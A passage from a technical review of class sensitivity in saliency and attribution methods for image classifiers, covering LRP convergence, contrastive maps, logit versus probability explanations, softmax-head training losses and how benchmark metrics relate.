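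| Steps | From "tench" | From "golden retriever" | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.80 |
| 2 | (5, 4) | (4, 5) | 0.976 |
| 3 | (14, 13) | (13, 14) | 0.997 |

The z⁺-rule would also divide this matrix by 3 to keep the total relevance constant, which doesn't change any direction. After three layers the two maps are nearly proportional. Software usually rescales maps before displaying them, so a reader would hardly see a difference.

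A matrix with a negative entry can avoid this. For example, [[1, −1], [1, 1]] rotates both vectors by the same angle, so their cosine similarity stays at 0 however many layers there are.

Sixt and colleagues proved that an infinite product of non-negative matrices converges in this way if the matrices approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are perpendicular. Fully connected layers meet these conditions. Convolutions converge more slowly because each one mixes only neighbouring positions. 1 × 1 convolutions converge only within each position, so the class can still affect how bright each position is.

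Real networks have a finite number of layers, so whether they converge far enough has to be measured. Sixt and colleagues replaced the relevance at the last layer with pairs of random vectors, propagated them back, and measured each pair's cosine similarity along the way. They used 200 images for each of three networks, including VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Almost all the methods with modified backward rules reached a similarity of at least 0.99. With the z⁺-rule, the median was above 0.999999 even in a six-layer network. On VGG-16, the maps for a Persian cat and a King Charles spaniel in the same photograph looked identical.

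DeepLIFT provides the best test of the mechanism. It propagates differences between the network's activations on the input image and on a reference image, and it tracks positive and negative relevance separately but lets each influence the other at every layer. DeepLIFT didn't converge, but it did when Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, as their theory predicted.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) objects that the earlier theories describe known behaviour without predicting anything new, though the DeepLIFT result is a counterexample. The paper proposes instead that these maps show the input information the network used in its decision, not a score for each input. This would explain why the maps look sensible, but a map that is the same for the cat and spaniel classes still doesn't show which animal supports which class.

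Sixt and colleagues also found a bug in the sanity checks of Adebayo and colleagues. The bug kept the maps of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM identical even when early layers had random weights, so the original result was too extreme. Guided backpropagation still fails the corrected test, because its map stays the same after the last layer is randomized.

LRP is a family of rules, and not all of them converge. The z-rule keeps negative contributions, and in networks with only linear layers, ReLU and max-pooling it gives the same result as Input × Gradient. Differences between the rules may explain why LRP appears class-sensitive in some comparisons and insensitive in others. In the 2024 study, partial LRP's map for the wrong class did almost as well as its map for the right one, which is what we would expect if partial LRP converges. But Sixt and colleagues did not test transformers,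 so this explanation remains a conjecture. Starting partial LRP from pairs of random vectors at the transformer's last layer would test it.

### Subtracting the shared map

Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, had already noticed the problem in AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. LRP gave almost identical maps for a picture's three most probable classes and even for a random group of ten others. They proposed contrastive LRP, which subtracts a second map:

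R_contrastive = max( 0, R_target − R_dual )

The dual map explains "not this class". One version starts the map from all the other classes, dividing the target's score equally among them. Another negates the target's weights in the last layer.

In the two-class example, the maps after three layers are (14, 13) for "tench" and (13, 14) for "golden retriever". Subtracting each map from the other and setting negative values to zero leaves (1, 0) and (0, 1). The new maps separate the classes perfectly, although the original maps shared 26 of their 27 units of relevance.

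After ten layers the total is 59,049 units and the two maps still differ by a single unit, so contrastive LRP gives the same result. The method can therefore rescale a tiny difference until it looks like strong evidence. Sixt and colleagues conclude that contrastive LRP doesn't resolve the underlying convergence, and the example supports this. Gu and colleagues found that it beat ordinary LRP at pointing to the right object and in a removal test, so the difference does contain real information about the class. But like CASE, contrastive LRP guarantees different maps by construction, so low overlap alone is little evidence of its correctness.

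Gu and colleagues explain the original problem differently. They argue that the active ReLUs and the max-pooling positions determine which pixels can receive relevance, and that both are the same for every class. But the plain gradient uses the same ReLUs and positions, and Nie and colleagues found that its maps change a great deal between classes. Limiting where relevance can go doesn't make the maps alike if the values can still vary in size and sign. Sixt and colleagues also reject this explanation, and their experiments with negative relevance support convergence better.

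One could also use the z-rule in the fully connected layers and a converging rule in the convolutional ones. Sixt and colleagues found that on VGG-16 this combination let the class change the brightness of whole regions but not the details inside them. It did not prevent convergence on ResNet-50, whose last convolutions work on a grid of only 7 × 7 positions and soon mix all of them.

### Discarding the sign

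Negative values carry class information even when the rule for propagating them is sound. With two classes, the gradients of the two probabilities are opposites (∇p₂ = −∇p₁), so taking absolute values makes their importance maps identical.

The original saliency maps take the absolute value of the gradient, as Nielsen and colleagues note. This removes the gradient's sign, as does squaring the gradient.

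Convergence can also produce signed maps that are nearly opposite. If we make the off-diagonal entries of the earlier matrix negative, giving [[2, −1], [−1, 2]], the cosine similarities after one, two and three steps are −0.80, −0.976 and −0.997. A user could tell these maps apart at once, but taking absolute values makes them as similar as those in the table above.

Rebuffi and colleagues compared several ways to combine the channels at one position into a single score. Their NormGrad multiplies the length of the gradient vector by the length of the activation vector, so signs have no effect. A "selective" version multiplies the two vectors channel by channel, drops the negative products and takes the length of what remains. Summing the products with their signs gives Input × Gradient at that layer.

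They tested these with the pointing game, which counts a hit if the highest-scoring pixel lies on or very near the object of the target class. The table gives the hit rates at each method's best layer, for small objects in pictures that also show another class:

| Treatment of signs | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored (NormGrad) | 72.2% | 64.8% |
| Positive products only (selective NormGrad) | 77.0% | 72.6% |
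| Signed sum | 81.9% | 74.5% |

Keeping only positive products is clearly better than ignoring the sign, and keeping the sign until after the sum is better still. The pointing game measures localisation rather than class sensitivity, but in these pictures a map that did not depend on the class would often point to the wrong object.

### Relevance propagation and the order of two steps

Relevance propagation, which Chefer, Gur and Wolf introduced in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2021), also keeps only positive values. In each block it computes

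Ā = average over heads of ( A ⊙ ∂f_c/∂A )⁺, and then R ← R + ĀR

where A is the matrix of attention weights, ⊙ multiplies matching entries and ⁺ sets negative ones to zero. R starts as the identity matrix, meaning that each token is relevant only to itself. After the last block, the class token's row of R is the importance map.

In *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020), their preceding paper, the same researchers criticised other methods for giving the same map for every class and wrote that their own method separates classes "by design". The relevance propagation rule does include a class term, f_c. In the 2024 study, however, the map for the wrong class kept more than half of the right-class fidelity area.

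One possible cause is that the rule drops negative values before it averages the heads. Suppose two heads each give the fish an attention weight of 0.4. The gradients in the two heads are 3 and −2 for "tench", and −3 and 2 for "golden retriever".

| Target class | Products in the two heads | Average first, then drop negatives | Drop negatives, then average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tench | 1.2, −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
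| Golden retriever | −1.2, 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |

Together, the heads make the fish evidence against a retriever, but the rule gives the fish a score of 0.4 in the retriever's map, two-thirds of its score in the tench's map. Later blocks can't correct this because entries of R can't decrease.

This explanation of the 2024 result is a conjecture. Swapping the two steps would test it and needs only a small change to the code. *Generic Attention-model Explainability by Weighted Relevance Accumulation* (2023) modifies the same method by weighting the residual connection and the attention in each block according to their influence on the output. The modified method still keeps only positive relevance, so it doesn't test the effect of the sign.

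Convergence is a less convincing explanation here, even though relevance propagation multiplies one non-negative matrix per block. With the z⁺-rule, the class determines only the starting vector, which the chain of matrices gradually makes irrelevant. Relevance propagation always starts from the class token, and the class enters every matrix through the gradient. So the theorem doesn't imply that maps for different classes become alike.

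### Multiplying by the input

Input × Gradient gives pixel i the score xᵢ × gᵢ, where gᵢ depends on the class and xᵢ does not. Each class's map is therefore its gradient multiplied by the same image, which Nielsen and colleagues describe as a "model-independent filter". A pixel with value zero scores zero for every class.

An example with four pixels shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose the pixel values are 8, 8, 1 and 1, and the absolute gradients are 1, 2, 1 and 2 for one class and 2, 1, 2 and 1 for the other, so their correlation is −1. Multiplying by the pixel values gives 8, 16, 1 and 2 for one class and 16, 8, 2 and 1 for the other, which raises the correlation to 0.54. Both maps mainly show that the first two pixels are bright.

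This makes absolute maps look alike, but signed maps still differ where the gradients have opposite signs. If a positive pixel's gradient changes from 3 to −3 with the class, its score also changes sign. The common factor therefore helps explain why Input × Gradient and Integrated Gradients maps look unchanged when the class changes, but it doesn't remove the class information from their ranking.

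Leaving out the multiplication is a poor fix, because a gradient alone doesn't show whether the input raised or lowered the logit. Changing the baseline of Integrated Gradients only changes the factor shared by all classes. With a black baseline, that factor is the pixel's brightness, so a dark stripe on the tench scores near zero for every class, while with a white baseline, white areas score near zero.

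CDAM also multiplies, but its input for each patch is a vector of 384 numbers, and it sums the 384 products. Switching to another class can change the balance between these products and flip the sign of a patch's score, even if the token's values stay the same. The factor shared across classes is mainly the attention weight. Maps for all classes are blank where attention is near zero, so they can also share an outline, particularly when shown as absolute values.

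### Where in the network the map is read

The same formula can separate classes at one layer but not at another. Rebuffi and colleagues found that features generally become more informative about the class towards the end of a convolutional network. Early layers respond to edges and textures that occur on both dogs and cats.

This is a particular problem for Grad-CAM, which averages the gradient over all positions and so uses the same channel weights everywhere. If a channel responds to the fur of both the dog and the cat, the map highlights both. At the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, the averaging loses no information, because the network averages over positions immediately afterwards and the gradient is therefore already the same at every position. At earlier layers the gradient varies, and averaging removes variation that could have helped distinguish the dog from the cat. At most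 layers of a ResNet-50, Grad-CAM did worse in the pointing game than always pointing to the centre of the image.

Multiplying activations by gradients without first averaging the gradients avoids this. Rebuffi and colleagues also combined such maps from many layers, which raised the hit rate on the difficult pictures from 81.9% to 83.8% for ResNet-50 and from 74.5% to 77.4% for VGG-16. Combining Grad-CAM maps in the same way lowered its rate for VGG-16 from 74.0% to 67.8%, presumably because the early maps added class-independent patterns. Earlier layers can therefore help, but only if the estimator keeps the gradient at each position.

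In a vision transformer, shifting the point where an estimator reads gradients by a single operation can remove the class signal completely. The head reads only the class token, so patch tokens can't affect the logit after the last attention layer, and their gradients there are exactly zero for every class. Brocki and colleagues say their Grad-CAM uses the outputs of the final attention layer. If it used only the patch tokens there, its maps would be blank. But it had a fidelity area of 643, so the code probably read an earlier point or included the class token's gradient in the average.

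CDAM has a similar pitfall just before the last attention layer, where layer normalisation gives each token a standard mean and spread. Brocki and colleagues report far better results when they compute CDAM on the normalised tokens. The reason is that normalisation cancels any change in the overall size of a token. Multiplying an unnormalised patch token by 1.1 leaves the logit unchanged, and it follows that

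Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ × ∂f_c / ∂Tᵢⱼ = 0

This is CDAM's own formula, and on unnormalised tokens it would give every patch a score of zero for every class, apart from rounding errors and a small constant the software adds to avoid dividing by zero. The calculation assumes that normalisation comes before attention, as in the transformers that Dosovitskiy and colleagues designed.

What the map explains also depends on the choice of layer. For example, at one DenseNet-201 layer, Grad-CAM passed the overlap test but left out most of the classifier's input.

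### SmoothGrad fails for another reason

SmoothGrad's difference in the wrong-class test was near zero because its maps were not correct to begin with, so none of the causes above is needed to explain it. Its maps did change with the class in the comparison by Deng and colleagues, and Sixt and colleagues list it among the methods that don't converge, because it averages true gradients.

Averaging over noisy copies probably doesn't remove the class signal either, since Smooth CDAM does the same with tokens and had the largest difference in the study. Unlike SmoothGrad, Smooth CDAM also multiplies by the token values and works near the head. Multiplying SmoothGrad's pixel gradients by the pixel values and repeating the test would show whether the missing multiplication explains SmoothGrad's result.

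### What newer transformer methods test

The strongest evidence for these causes comes from convolutional networks, and recent transformer methods tend to change several things at once. *FocusViT*, presented at AISTATS 2026, combines attention maps with class-specific gradients and gives each head its own weight. It also skips layers, using validation results to choose the ones that make the explanation more faithful. According to its abstract, its explanations are more faithful and sparser than those of existing methods, but only "competitive" in class sensitivity. Even a clear improvement in class sensitivity would not show whether the gradients, the head weights or the choice of layers had caused it.

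Separating the causes would require comparing variants that differ in one step, all run on the two-object set. For relevance propagation, one variant would average the heads before dropping negative values, and another would keep the negative values throughout. If the wrong-class area fell from 350 towards zero with either variant, the loss of sign would be the main cause. If it stayed high with both, the cause would be something else, perhaps how the method accumulates relevance over twelve blocks.

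## Class-independent parts of the classifier's output

Even an estimator with sound rules can give similar maps for two classes, because part of the network's output may be common to both. Take a classifier with three inputs and two classes, whose logits are

f₁ = 2a + 10b

f₂ = 2c + 10b

If all three inputs are 1, both logits are 12. Input × Gradient, which is exact for a linear model without constant terms, gives a, b and c the scores (2, 10, 0) for class 1 and (0, 10, 2) for class 2. The cosine similarity of the two maps is 100/104 = 0.96. Yet b does not affect which class wins. Removing it lowers both logits to 2 and leaves both probabilities at 50%, whereas removing a lowers the probability of class 1 to 12%. Applying Input × Gradient to the difference f₁ − f₂ instead gives (2, 0, −2), so b scores zero.

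The wrong-class test would give these maps a low score even though they are exact. If we record f₁, the summed gap between the LIF and MIF outputs is 20 with the map for class 1 and 16 with the map for class 2. The difference divided by the right-class gap is only 0.2.

### What the softmax leaves open

Adding the same function g of the input to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because the factor e^g cancels between the numerator and the denominator. It does change the gradient of every logit, because ∇(f_c + g) = ∇f_c + ∇g. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that g can be any function, so someone could make the logit maps look like anything without changing any prediction. They conclude that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own".

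*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on a VGG-19 trained on ImageNet. After the alteration, the Grad-CAM map of the logit highlighted the upper left corner of the picture instead of the soccer ball, while the map of the probability stayed the same.

Ordinary training may not produce anything like the sabotaged network. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) derives how softmax cross-entropy, the usual training loss, changes with each logit. The derivative for class k is pₖ − tₖ, where pₖ is the softmax probability and tₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Both the p's and the t's sum to 1, so the derivatives sum to zero. Plain gradient descent therefore keeps the average of the classes' weight vectors in a linear classification head at its random initial value,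 usually near zero. Optimisers that scale each weight's step separately can change this average, but nothing in the loss pushes the head towards a large part common to all classes.

Srinivas and Fleuret also raise a problem for removal tests. Every logit splits into two terms:

f_c = log p_c + log Σₖ e^(fₖ)

The second term is the same for all classes. They interpret the logits as log-densities, so this term measures how typical the picture is of what the network has learned, regardless of class. Blurring may therefore lower the logit partly by making the picture less typical. For this reason, they recommend measuring the change in probability or accuracy instead of the change in the logit.

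Brocki and colleagues record only logits, with good reason, since blurring the tench raises the retriever's probability without changing its logit. However, neither the logit nor the probability is enough by itself. Recording the logits of both objects would show whether one or both changed.

### Logits, probabilities and differences

The gradient of the log-probability removes any part common to all logits. Since log p_c = f_c − log Σₖ e^(fₖ), differentiating gives

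∇log p_c = ∇f_c − Σₖ pₖ ∇fₖ

The gradient of the target class's log-probability under softmax is the gradient of the target logit minus the probability-weighted mean of all the logit gradients. If every logit includes the same additive term g, then ∇g appears in both the target gradient and the mean, and it cancels because the probabilities sum to 1.

The gradient of the probability itself is p_c times this. Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, rearrange it so that the target is compared only with its rivals:

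∇p_c = p_c (1 − p_c) × [ ∇f_c − Σ_{s≠c} αₛ ∇fₛ ], with αₛ = pₛ / (1 − p_c)

They call the expression in square brackets the weighted contrast. The weights αₛ sum to 1, and each rival class is weighted in proportion to its probability. For a given image and target class, the three kinds of gradient differ only by a positive factor, so they rank the inputs identically.

| Output explained | Map for class 1 | Map for class 2 | Cosine similarity |
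|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | (2, 10, 0) | (0, 10, 2) | 0.96 |
| Log-probability | (1, 0, −1) | (−1, 0, 1) | −1 |
| Probability | (0.5, 0, −0.5) | (−0.5, 0, 0.5) | −1 |
| Logit minus the other logit | (2, 0, −2) | (−2, 0, 2) | −1 |

Cai (2025) proves in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* that the Grad-CAM map of a probability is a weighted sum of differences between logit maps, as long as the logit maps are subtracted before Grad-CAM sets negative sums to zero. In a picture of a tiger cat and a boxer dog, the logit map for "tiger cat" also highlighted the boxer, while the probability map did not.

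The choice between probability and log-probability can affect Integrated Gradients, because p_c changes along the path from the baseline and is no longer one common factor.

When only two classes are plausible, any estimator whose scores are linear in the gradient produces contrastive maps that are exact opposites. The low similarity between these maps is therefore weak evidence of correctness, just as it is for CASE and contrastive LRP.

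### Tests on lookalike classes

Wang and Wang tested the weighted contrast on networks that distinguish similar things, such as 200 bird species or 100 aircraft types. They used only pictures where the second most probable class had a probability above 0.1. For each of the top two classes, they kept only the pixels with positive scores, or only those with negative scores, and blurred the rest. They then measured that class's share of the two classes' combined probability.

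These are the results for Grad-CAM on a VGG-16, for the second most probable bird. Its share was 0.290 in the intact pictures.

| Pixels kept sharp | Map of the logit | Weighted contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Those with positive scores | 0.406 | 0.776 |
| Those with negative scores | 0.418 | 0.137 |

With the logit map, it made almost no difference whether the pixels supposedly for the bird or those supposedly against it stayed sharp, whereas the two groups had opposite effects with the weighted contrast. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the test with their own fine-tuned network and found a similar pattern, with values of 0.461 and 0.402 for the logit map and 0.759 and 0.199 for the weighted contrast.

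The measure favours contrastive maps, though, because it also compares the two birds. A map of the logit should predict the logit, which this test doesn't record. The same objection applies to another experiment, in which Wang and Wang changed every pixel slightly in the direction given by the sign of its score. Across nine convolutional networks and 50,000 ImageNet pictures, the weighted contrast raised the target's probability and the accuracy most. Eriksson and colleagues remark that one would expect an explanation of the probability to do best when the test measures the probability.

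Wang and Wang also tried two simpler contrasts. One subtracted only the strongest rival's map, which made the maps of the top two classes exact opposites and left out the third. In one picture, the bird's head supported both the leading class, groove-billed ani, and the third, shiny cowbird, but only the weighted version showed that it supported the cowbird more.

Subtracting the plain average of all the other classes' maps left Grad-CAM's maps almost unchanged, which suggests that this network had little evidence common to every class. Wang and Wang attribute the small change partly to the division by 199, the number of other species. But averaging would not shrink a part common to all 199 maps, so subtracting it would have changed the result visibly. The maps for the top two birds were probably alike because the two species look alike and the network used the same features for both.

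### When one class has nearly all the probability

The factor p_c (1 − p_c) is 0.25 when the target's probability is 50% and about 0.001 when it is 99.9%. Using the log-probability instead leaves the factor 1 − p_c, which is no longer small for improbable targets but is still small for nearly certain ones.

A common factor matters only because computers have limited precision, since software rescales each map before displaying it. In one of Cai's examples, a ResNet-18 gave "axolotl" a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds that to 1, so 1 − p_c becomes exactly zero and the target's own gradient drops out of the sum. The logit map highlighted the axolotl, but the probability map did not.

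To fix this, Cai explains the sum f_c + log p_c. When the network is certain, the second term vanishes and the logit map remains. But the first term also restores the shared evidence. In the three-input example, the maps become (3, 10, −1) and (−1, 10, 3), and their cosine similarity is still 0.85.

High confidence also weakens the contrast. Eriksson and colleagues repeated the bird test on pictures where the second class had a probability below 0.1 and the top class had an average probability of 0.985. Keeping only the pixels with positive scores gave an average of 0.981 with the logit map and 0.979 with the weighted contrast. When no other class stands out, the weights αₛ spread over many classes whose maps tend to cancel, so little is subtracted. They found the same effect with a vision transformer that classifies food. The contrastive version of an attention-based method added detail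 when two dishes were about equally probable, but hardly changed the map when one was far more probable than the others.

Lerma and Lucas recommend logits for Grad-CAM, because it is prone to vanishing gradients, and probabilities for Integrated Gradients, because its path also covers images on which the network is less certain. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports nearly the reverse, with Grad-CAM and related methods tending to do better on probabilities and integration-based methods on logits. Choosing logits or probabilities by the family of estimator alone therefore seems unwise.

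### Training the head with another loss

Another way to deal with the shared part is to choose a training loss that doesn't ignore it. In *How to Probe*, Gairola and colleagues froze pretrained networks and trained two linear heads on the features of each. One head used softmax cross-entropy. The other used binary cross-entropy, which asks a separate yes-or-no question about each class:

L = −Σ_c [ t_c log σ(f_c) + (1 − t_c) log(1 − σ(f_c)) ], with σ(f) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

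Suppose the correct class has a logit of 2 and the only other class has a logit of 0. Adding 10 to both leaves the softmax loss at 0.13 but raises the binary loss from 0.82 to 10.0, because the incorrect class now has a sigmoid probability close to 1.

Gairola and colleagues scored the maps with the grid pointing game, which measures the share of positive importance in the right cell of a mosaic. These are the scores for layer-wise relevance propagation on ResNet-50 networks:

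| Pretraining | Softmax head | Binary head |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | 52% | 92% |
| MoCo v2 | 50% | 80% |
| BYOL | 48% | 66% |
| CLIP | 19% | 51% |

Like DINO, MoCo v2 and BYOL train on images without labels, while CLIP trains on images paired with text. The feature extractor was the same within each row, so the differences must come from the heads. Integrated Gradients also improved, but Input × Gradient and Grad-CAM improved consistently only on B-cos networks, which are designed so that training aligns their weights with the input.

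Gairola and colleagues suspect that the shift invariance of the softmax is the cause. They illustrate this with two heads that differ only by a vector added to every class's weights, so their predictions are identical. For the class "bighorn", one head's map scored 65.7% and the other's 11.9%.

The score changes so strongly because it counts only positive importance. Suppose the right cell has an importance of 3 and the wrong cell −3, so the right cell's share of the positive importance is 100%. If a shared part adds 40 to both cells for every class, the values become 43 and 37, and the share drops to 54% without changing any prediction.

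This demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't prove that it explains the results in the table, since training on another loss also changes the differences between the classes' weights. If softmax training leaves the average weight vector near zero, the softmax heads never had a large shared part.

More likely, the two losses put the zero point in different places. When the average weights are near zero, a positive score means that a region supports the target more than it supports the average class. A cat's fur supports "golden retriever" more than it supports the average of 1,000 classes that include trucks and teapots, so the cat's cell can score above zero. Binary cross-entropy penalises every positive retriever logit on a picture of a cat, which pushes such scores below zero. One could test this by shifting every class's weight vector in the softmax head by the same amount, so that their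 average matches the binary head's. The softmax head's predictions would stay the same, and if its grid score rose to the binary head's level, the zero point would fully explain the difference.

The gains were smaller on vision transformers. With the predecessor of relevance propagation, the score rose from 31% to 43% on a DINO model, from 34% to 50% on a model trained with labels, and from 48% to 52% on one trained with MoCo v3. Accuracy changed by at most 1.2 points. Attention rollout also gained 0.4 to 4.8 points, which is puzzling because Gairola and colleagues describe it as multiplying the attention matrices of successive layers, and those matrices are identical for both heads. Unless they used a version with gradients, something other than the maps must have changed, perhaps the choice of test pictures. A gain of four or five points on these models is therefore weak evidence, but the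 gains of 12 and 16 points are stronger evidence.

On ordinary photographs, the share of positive importance inside the object's bounding box rose by only 0.2 to 2.3 points for the same transformer method. The head matters most when the image also contains objects of other classes.

The loss also affected the other two criteria. With a binary head, most estimators produced maps with a higher Gini index and lower entropy, and for most, the predictions were more stable when the least important pixels were removed first. The structure of the head also mattered. Replacing the linear binary head on the DINO ResNet-50 with a three-layer B-cos head raised the grid score of Integrated Gradients from 70% to 89% and accuracy from 70.6% to 73.1%, but ordinary multi-layer heads lowered the grid scores on ImageNet.

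### When similar maps are correct

Evidence that two classes share can still decide the prediction if a third class lacks it. If the first example also has a third class with a fixed logit of 5, the logits with all inputs at 1 are 12, 12 and 5, and the third class has a probability of 0.05%. Without b, the logits are 2, 2 and 5, and its probability rises to 91%. So b is the main reason why classes 1 and 2 both score higher than class 3. Their maps should therefore be nearly the same, as (2, 10, 0) and (0, 10, 2) are.

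Here, the log-probability map gives b a score of about 0.005, compared with 1 for a, because a gradient describes only small changes, and a small change in b hardly affects a class that is so far behind. Someone relying on this map would wrongly conclude that b doesn't matter, although removing it changes the prediction.

A contrastive map answers the question "Why P rather than Q?" (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023, *Counterfactual-based Saliency Map*), but it can hide what a developer needs to see. If a classifier recognises every freshwater fish by the water around it, the contrast between "tench" and another freshwater fish removes the water from the map, while the logit map shows it. Wang and Wang found that maps of logits locate the object better and maps of probabilities bring out the differences between classes. They don't claim that the contrast is always better, and they base the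 choice on the map's purpose.

Shared evidence does not explain every pair of similar maps, but removing part of the image can test whether it explains a given pair. Gu and colleagues show a picture of a zebra and an elephant in which ordinary LRP highlighted both animals for either class. The zebra map would be correct if blurring the elephant lowered the zebra logit about as much as the map implies. If the logit hardly changed, the estimator would be at fault.

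### What a benchmark has to specify

A class-sensitivity score therefore has no clear meaning unless the benchmark specifies which output the maps explain and which output the test records. The two should match, but researchers can mismatch them without noticing because, as Wang and Wang point out, classifiers in the PyTorch library usually leave out the final softmax. Popular tools then explain the logit, even with methods such as Integrated Gradients that Wang and Wang regard as intended for probabilities. For a contrastive map, the benchmark must also specify the rival class, or the weights given to several rivals, and subtract before discarding negative scores.

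The description should also include the loss used to train the head, at least where a score counts only positive importance. Brocki and colleagues used a linear head on a frozen DINO network in their tests, and Gairola and colleagues found that the head made a large difference in this kind of set-up.

Most importantly, the benchmark needs an estimate of how similar the correct maps for the two objects would be. The box test could provide one with almost no extra computation, because each blurred picture already yields both objects' logits. If the two logits rise and fall together over the 100 squares, even a perfect map of the wrong class will predict the recorded logit well. In the three-input example, removing one input at a time lowers f₁ by 2, 10 and 0 and f₂ by 0, 10 and 2. These changes have a correlation of 0.93, so a perfect map of the right class would score only 0.07 higher than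 a perfect map of the wrong one.

The shared part was probably small on the two-object set. If the logits of both objects had depended mainly on the same pixels, CDAM and Grad-CAM would have been unlikely to reach ratios above 1.

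## How the three scores relate and how stable the rankings are

Brocki and colleagues suggest that the correctness and compactness metrics are "orthogonal", meaning that an estimator's score on one gives no information about its score on the other. They note that relevance propagation has the least compact maps of the ten estimators but a high level of correctness. One estimator can't establish that the metrics are unrelated, but the correlation across all ten is a rough test. The correlations in this section are calculated from the published tables.

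### Correctness and compactness

| Estimators included | Measure of correctness | Correlation with compactness (arithmetic) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | Fidelity area | −0.10 | −0.69 to 0.57 |
| All ten | Box sensitivity | 0.02 | −0.62 to 0.64 |
| Nine, without SmoothGrad | Fidelity area | 0.03 | −0.65 to 0.68 |
| Seven, without the three forms of CDAM | Fidelity area | −0.46 | −0.90 to 0.45 |

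All scores come from the two-object set. The first three correlations are close to zero, but their intervals are so wide that a fairly strong relation in either direction would also fit the data. Narrowing them to ±0.2 would take about a hundred estimators.

The intervals also assume that the estimators are independent, but three of the ten are variants of CDAM. Without them, the correlation suggests a moderate trade-off, although seven estimators are too few to confirm it. Counting negative scores by their absolute values could change the correlation again, because it would lower the compactness of the signed estimators.

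Each estimator produced a map for each of 1,000 pictures, so one could also test whether an estimator's more compact maps have larger fidelity areas. This would use far more data, but it requires scores for individual pictures, which can't be recovered from the published averages.

### Correctness and class sensitivity

The fidelity area correlates at 0.83 with the difference in the wrong-class test, with an interval from 0.42 to 0.96. Most of this correlation follows from the definition, because the difference is the fidelity area minus the wrong-class area. If these two areas were uncorrelated but varied as much as they do in the study, the correlation would still be 0.78.

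The fidelity area on the random set is not part of that subtraction. Its correlation with the wrong-class difference is only 0.40, and falls to 0.01 without SmoothGrad, which scores near zero on both. For the remaining nine estimators, the fidelity area on the two-object set has a correlation of 0.85 with the difference. With so few estimators, the interval around the 0.01 correlation is wide, from −0.66 to 0.67, but these figures are no basis for inferring class sensitivity from good fidelity on ordinary pictures.

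### How the ranking changes on the random set

| Estimator | Fidelity area, random set | Rank, random set | Rank, two-object set | Box sensitivity, random set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance propagation | 957 | 1 | 3 (tied) | 12.7 |
| Smooth CDAM | 890 | 2 | 1 | 11.9 |
| Attention map | 771 | 3 | 8 | 9.1 |
| Integrated CDAM | 753 | 4 | 2 | 12.9 |
| Grad-CAM | 733 | 5 | 3 (tied) | 9.0 |
| Partial LRP | 674 | 6 | 9 | 8.4 |
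| Integrated Gradients | 644 | 7 | 6 | 8.3 |
| CDAM | 623 | 8 | 5 | 11.3 |
| Input × Gradient | 465 | 9 | 7 | 3.1 |
| SmoothGrad | −10 | 10 | 10 | 0.2 |

The attention map ignores the target class, yet it rises from eighth place to third and beats CDAM by 771 to 623.

A map that ignores the class loses little of its score when a picture has one main object. Suppose a fish, water, grass and sky contribute 4, 1, 0 and 0 to the tench logit. A map that marks whatever stands out ranks the fish first and perhaps the water second. That ranking has a summed gap of 3×4 + 1×1 = 13, the highest possible. In the earlier four-patch picture that also contained a dog, a map that was the same for every class reached only 10 out of a possible 16 because it ranked the dog too high.

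This explains why the attention map does well, but not why CDAM does worse. CDAM's LIF area on the random set is 1,423, close to the best. Its MIF area is 801, the worst of all ten and slightly worse than SmoothGrad's 796, so blurring the patches that CDAM ranks highest lowers the logit unusually slowly. Integrated CDAM reduces the MIF area to 696 and Smooth CDAM to 591, which suggests that a single gradient may rank the top patches badly. This is possibly because several patches of the object carry the same evidence, so a small change to any one of them hardly affects the logit.

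CDAM still beats the attention map on the box test, 11.3 to 9.1. But the attention map does about as well as Grad-CAM on that test, which scores 9.0, while on the two-object set the attention map scores 4.8 and Grad-CAM 8.6.

Brocki and colleagues report that relevance propagation leads on the random set, but they write in their abstract that all three forms of CDAM "excel across all three benchmarks". Plain CDAM's eighth place in fidelity doesn't fit that claim. They recommend trying plain CDAM first because the other two forms require computing many maps. For pictures with one main object, relevance propagation looks like a better first choice if fidelity is the aim, since it doesn't require many maps either.

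### Whether the metrics give consistent results

A ranking can also change because the metric is noisy. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) introduces MetaQuantus, a framework for studying this problem. It tests whether a metric behaves consistently, because there are no correct maps for checking whether the metric measures the right property.

They add noise to the images or to the network's weights. Weak noise leaves the predicted class unchanged, so a metric's scores should stay about the same. Strong noise changes the prediction, so the scores should change too. For each strength, they compute two numbers between 0 and 1:

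- The p-value of a Wilcoxon test that compares the scores before and after, averaged over repetitions. For strong noise, they use one minus this value.
- A rate of agreement. For weak noise, this is the share of ranks that stay the same when the metric ranks several estimators. For strong noise, it is the share of scores that get worse.

The average of the four numbers is the metric's overall score. These are some results on ImageNet, where each metric ranked three estimators:

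| Metric | Related criterion | Overall score | Ranks unchanged, noisy images | Ranks unchanged, noisy weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-flipping | Correctness | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Faithfulness Correlation | Correctness | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Gini index | Compactness | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Entropy | Compactness | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Random Logit | Class sensitivity | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

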